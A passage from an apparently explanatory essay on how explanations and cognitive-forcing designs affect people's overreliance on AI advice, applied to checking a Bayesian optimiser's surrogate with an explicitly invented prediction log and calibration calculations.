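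The maze explanation was also unusually informative. An unbroken route from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, and a route through a wall shows that the AI made a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on Shapley values do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the study, Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task itself, and that they may need to build some.

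### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

Doctors relied more on an AI's wrong advice when the explanation was in words. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four set-ups: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map of the image regions that influenced it, with a written explanation, and with both. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, separately from whether the finding was correct.

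When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the map alone. In the clearest comparison with no explanation, where the advice was wrong but most of the explanation was correct, text made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI.

Accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly between the set-ups, because text also helped in some cases. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with the heat map. Text apparently made participants agree with the AI more often, whether or not its advice was right. They still preferred text to the other formats, and thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though both were equally accurate.

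The effort of checking explains only part of this. Participants spent an average of 42.8 seconds on an image with a text explanation and 36.0 seconds on one with no explanation, so they probably read the text. But an explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung and attribute it to the wrong disease. Someone who checks the description against the image will find that it matches, and may trust the diagnosis more. A faithful explanation of a poor surrogate could mislead people in the same way, because it would match the surrogate every time they compared the two.

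Examples can also make wrong advice more convincing. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 images. Participants had a reference picture of each species, and they could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right on seven images. One group saw no explanation, one saw the influential parts of the image highlighted by SHAP, one saw two similar images from the AI's training data, and one saw similar images with highlights.

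| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Taken together, the two groups that saw examples were significantly less likely than the group without explanations to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. The difference could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percentage points. The analysis was exploratory. Each person had at most five chances to resist a wrong suggestion, and the team entered a score of 50% for anyone who had none.

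In the second part of the study, participants guessed what the AI would suggest for four new images. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples correctly guessed its suggestion 33.6 points more often than people who saw only highlights. Examples therefore made the AI's mistakes easier to predict, but they also made them more persuasive. Casolin and colleagues suggest that participants may have worked out what the AI was predicting without understanding why.

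### Deciding before seeing the advice

All of Casolin's participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think as they decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds with 199 online workers. The workers saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

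One group had no AI. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also saw the AI's stated confidence when it was uncertain. The forcing groups faced one of these obstacles:

- They made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could revise the choice.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater for people who like effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it harder to simply accept the advice. They add that it reduced reliance on correct advice too.

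Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk with 373 participants. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on those judgements, most markedly among people who dislike effortful thinking. These people had also benefited least in Buçinca's study.

Holding back part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) tested this in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one, with 210 people, on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the maze results, because a complete path is easier to check than one with gaps.

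The kind of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer questions about the plan before they judged the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but those questions reduced overreliance less. Asking both kinds was no better than asking about assumptions alone.

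A surrogate's hidden assumptions include its prior mean and kernel. An optimiser's interface could prompt users to identify which parts of a curve come from evaluations and which from the prior before they use the curve to narrow the search. Ghosh's results make this worth trying, but reviewing a writing plan is quite different from reading a statistical model.

### Uncertainty in search tasks

Confidence bands on plots show where a surrogate is unsure, but they help only people who can read them. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020), 21 people worked with a Bayesian optimiser to find the highest point on a curve. In each round the optimiser chose a position, and the participant told it the curve's height there. The screen showed the surrogate's mean and confidence band. Participants found higher points, and found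 them sooner, than the optimiser did when given truthful answers.

This does not show that people trusted the surrogate appropriately, because they could also see the true curve. Participants knew where the peak was and gave false answers to push the optimiser towards it. For instance, someone might exaggerate the height next to an unexplored region so that the optimiser would look there next. The average answer was about 20 points from the truth on a scale from 0 to 100.

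The display seemed to help people predict how the optimiser would react. In a small pilot without the display, people were much worse at steering the optimiser. But most of the 21 participants had technical backgrounds, and nine reported good knowledge of Gaussian processes.

The false answers also made the surrogate describe the curve less accurately. An explanation of that surrogate would include heights that participants had invented, even though the search had gone well. An experiment on over-trust would have to hide the true curve and ask people what they believe about it.

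Honda, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model*, hid the curves from participants but showed them no surrogate or optimiser. Each of 44 participants explored eight curves by choosing ten points on each. Before seeing the value at a point, they rated how well they could predict it. The team drew the curves from a Gaussian process, which let them control how smooth the curves were and how far their values ranged.

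People felt less uncertain as they saw more points. They felt much less uncertain about smooth curves than about jagged ones, and slightly more uncertain about curves with a wider range. A Gaussian process's standard deviation follows the same pattern when its kernel is right. But participants first saw an example of the type of curve they would explore, whereas the user of an optimiser often does not know how smooth the objective function is. The reported results also include no comparison of people's ratings with their errors, so we cannot tell whether the ratings were calibrated.

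If smoothness makes people feel certain, a plot of a surrogate could mislead them, because the predicted mean is smooth far from any evaluation, whatever the objective function does there. Honda's participants also saw less value in each further observation as they went on, and this decline was steepest for smooth curves. The flat stretch in the earlier two-evaluation example might therefore look certain and seem not worth testing. Nobody has shown this with a surrogate, but it would be easy to test with Honda's method.

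### What a check costs in an optimiser

None of these experiments measured whether people check an optimiser's explanation, so applying the cost-of-checking account to optimisers is an inference. The rule p × b > c suggests why people might not check. Checking a highlighted route in a maze takes seconds, but to check fully whether a setting has any effect beyond 2, an engineer must use up an evaluation, which could take a week.

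Suppose acting on a false claim about the setting would waste five evaluations. If the claim has a 30% chance of being false, a check is worthwhile because it uses one evaluation and saves 1.5 on average. If the chance is 10%, the check saves only half an evaluation on average, and a sensible engineer might skip it. The check's result also helps the search, so checking is somewhat more worthwhile than this calculation implies.

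But the engineer has to estimate p, and over-trust makes the estimate too low. Someone who thinks the chance of error is 5% will skip the check even if the real chance is 50%. Even someone with good reason to skip a check can be wrong to treat the claim as established.

If the account holds for optimisers, interfaces should offer checks that take seconds and need no extra evaluations. Such a check is useful only if a poor surrogate can fail it, which rules out fidelity scores. A better check would test the surrogate against the real results that every search already has.

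### A log of ten predictions

Before each evaluation, the surrogate predicts a result for the chosen setting. The software could save that prediction and show it next to the real result. The table shows an invented log from a search for a network with a low error, with errors given in per cent. A setting is "near" if it resembles one that the optimiser had already evaluated, and "far" otherwise.

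| Trial | Setting | Predicted error | 95% interval | Actual error | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | far | 14.0 | 10.1–17.9 | 19.5 | no |
| 2 | near | 13.0 | 11.0–15.0 | 13.8 | yes |
| 3 | far | 13.5 | 9.6–17.4 | 18.9 | no |
| 4 | near | 12.0 | 10.0–14.0 | 11.4 | yes |
| 5 | near | 11.5 | 10.5–12.5 | 12.3 | yes |
| 6 | far | 12.5 | 9.6–15.4 | 14.6 | yes |
| 7 | near | 11.0 | 10.0–12.0 | 12.4 | no |
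| 8 | near | 11.2 | 10.2–12.2 | 10.9 | yes |
| 9 | far | 12.0 | 9.1–14.9 | 16.2 | no |
| 10 | near | 10.8 | 9.8–11.8 | 11.3 | yes |

The intervals missed four of the ten results. If they were calibrated, each would have a 5% chance of missing, so the expected number of misses would be 0.5. The probability of four or more is

1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, so the surrogate is almost certainly overconfident. The calculation works even though the optimiser chose the settings, because a correct surrogate's next interval has a 95% chance of containing the next result, whatever happened before. The intervals must allow for measurement noise as well as uncertainty about the function, or even a good surrogate will miss too often.

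Eight of the ten results in the log, including all four misses, were worse than predicted, so the surrogate is too optimistic. Its typical error was about 1.9 times the stated standard deviation, which suggests that the bands on its plots should be roughly twice as wide. Three of the four misses were at far settings. The surrogate may be least reliable there, but at least three misses would fall there by chance about 12% of the time.

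The search itself went well, bringing the error down to 10.9%, so the final result alone would not have revealed the problem.

A log of ten results can reveal severe overconfidence but cannot measure it precisely. Four misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A log with few misses is also weak evidence that the intervals are reliable. If they contained only 80% of results, a log of ten would still have at most one miss 38% of the time. The log also gives no direct evidence about regions the optimiser never tried, so a user who sees few misses could become too confident about those regions.

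### Other checks that need no extra evaluations

*Errors on held-out evaluations* are available even if nobody saved the earlier predictions. The software removes one result, refits the surrogate to the rest and predicts the missing result. In the two-evaluation example, it predicts 0.61 at x = 1, where the actual result was 0.5, and 0.30 at x = 0, where the actual result was 1. The standard deviation is 0.80 both times, so both results fall inside their 95% intervals. The user learns that the two evaluations predict each other only roughly, but nothing about x = 4.

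*Marks where no data exist* would address that gap. A plot could be grey wherever more than half of the surrogate's prior variance remains after the evaluations. In the example, 55% of the variance remains at x = 2 and nearly all of it at x = 4, so the flat stretch would be grey. This rule depends on the kernel, so the plot should also show the evaluations as dots.

A partial dependence plot needs a different mark because each point averages many combinations of the other settings. The software could state what share of those combinations has no evaluation nearby. In the earlier example with layer width and dropout, the share would be 50% for narrow layers and zero for wide ones. Readers would then see that half of the misleading average was a guess.

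*A prediction by the user before each result* is closest to cognitive forcing. The engineer writes down an expected result and a range before seeing the surrogate's prediction, and later compares both predictions with the real result. Writing this down takes perhaps half a minute, which is short next to an evaluation that takes hours. Over several rounds, the engineer would see whether they or the surrogate predict better. The method can reveal false beliefs about a neglected region only if someone eventually evaluates a setting there.

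Of these four designs, only asking the user for a prediction has a close parallel in the experiments. One of Buçinca's groups and all of Casolin's participants answered before they saw an AI's advice, and Honda's participants rated how predictable each point was before they saw its value. None of these participants was working with an optimiser's explanation. Colella's participants and the four CoExBO experts saw displays of a surrogate's uncertainty, but neither study tested whether the display alone reduced over-trust. None of these experiments gave people a prediction log, held-out errors or marks for missing data, so the case for those designs rests on the statistics and the maze results.
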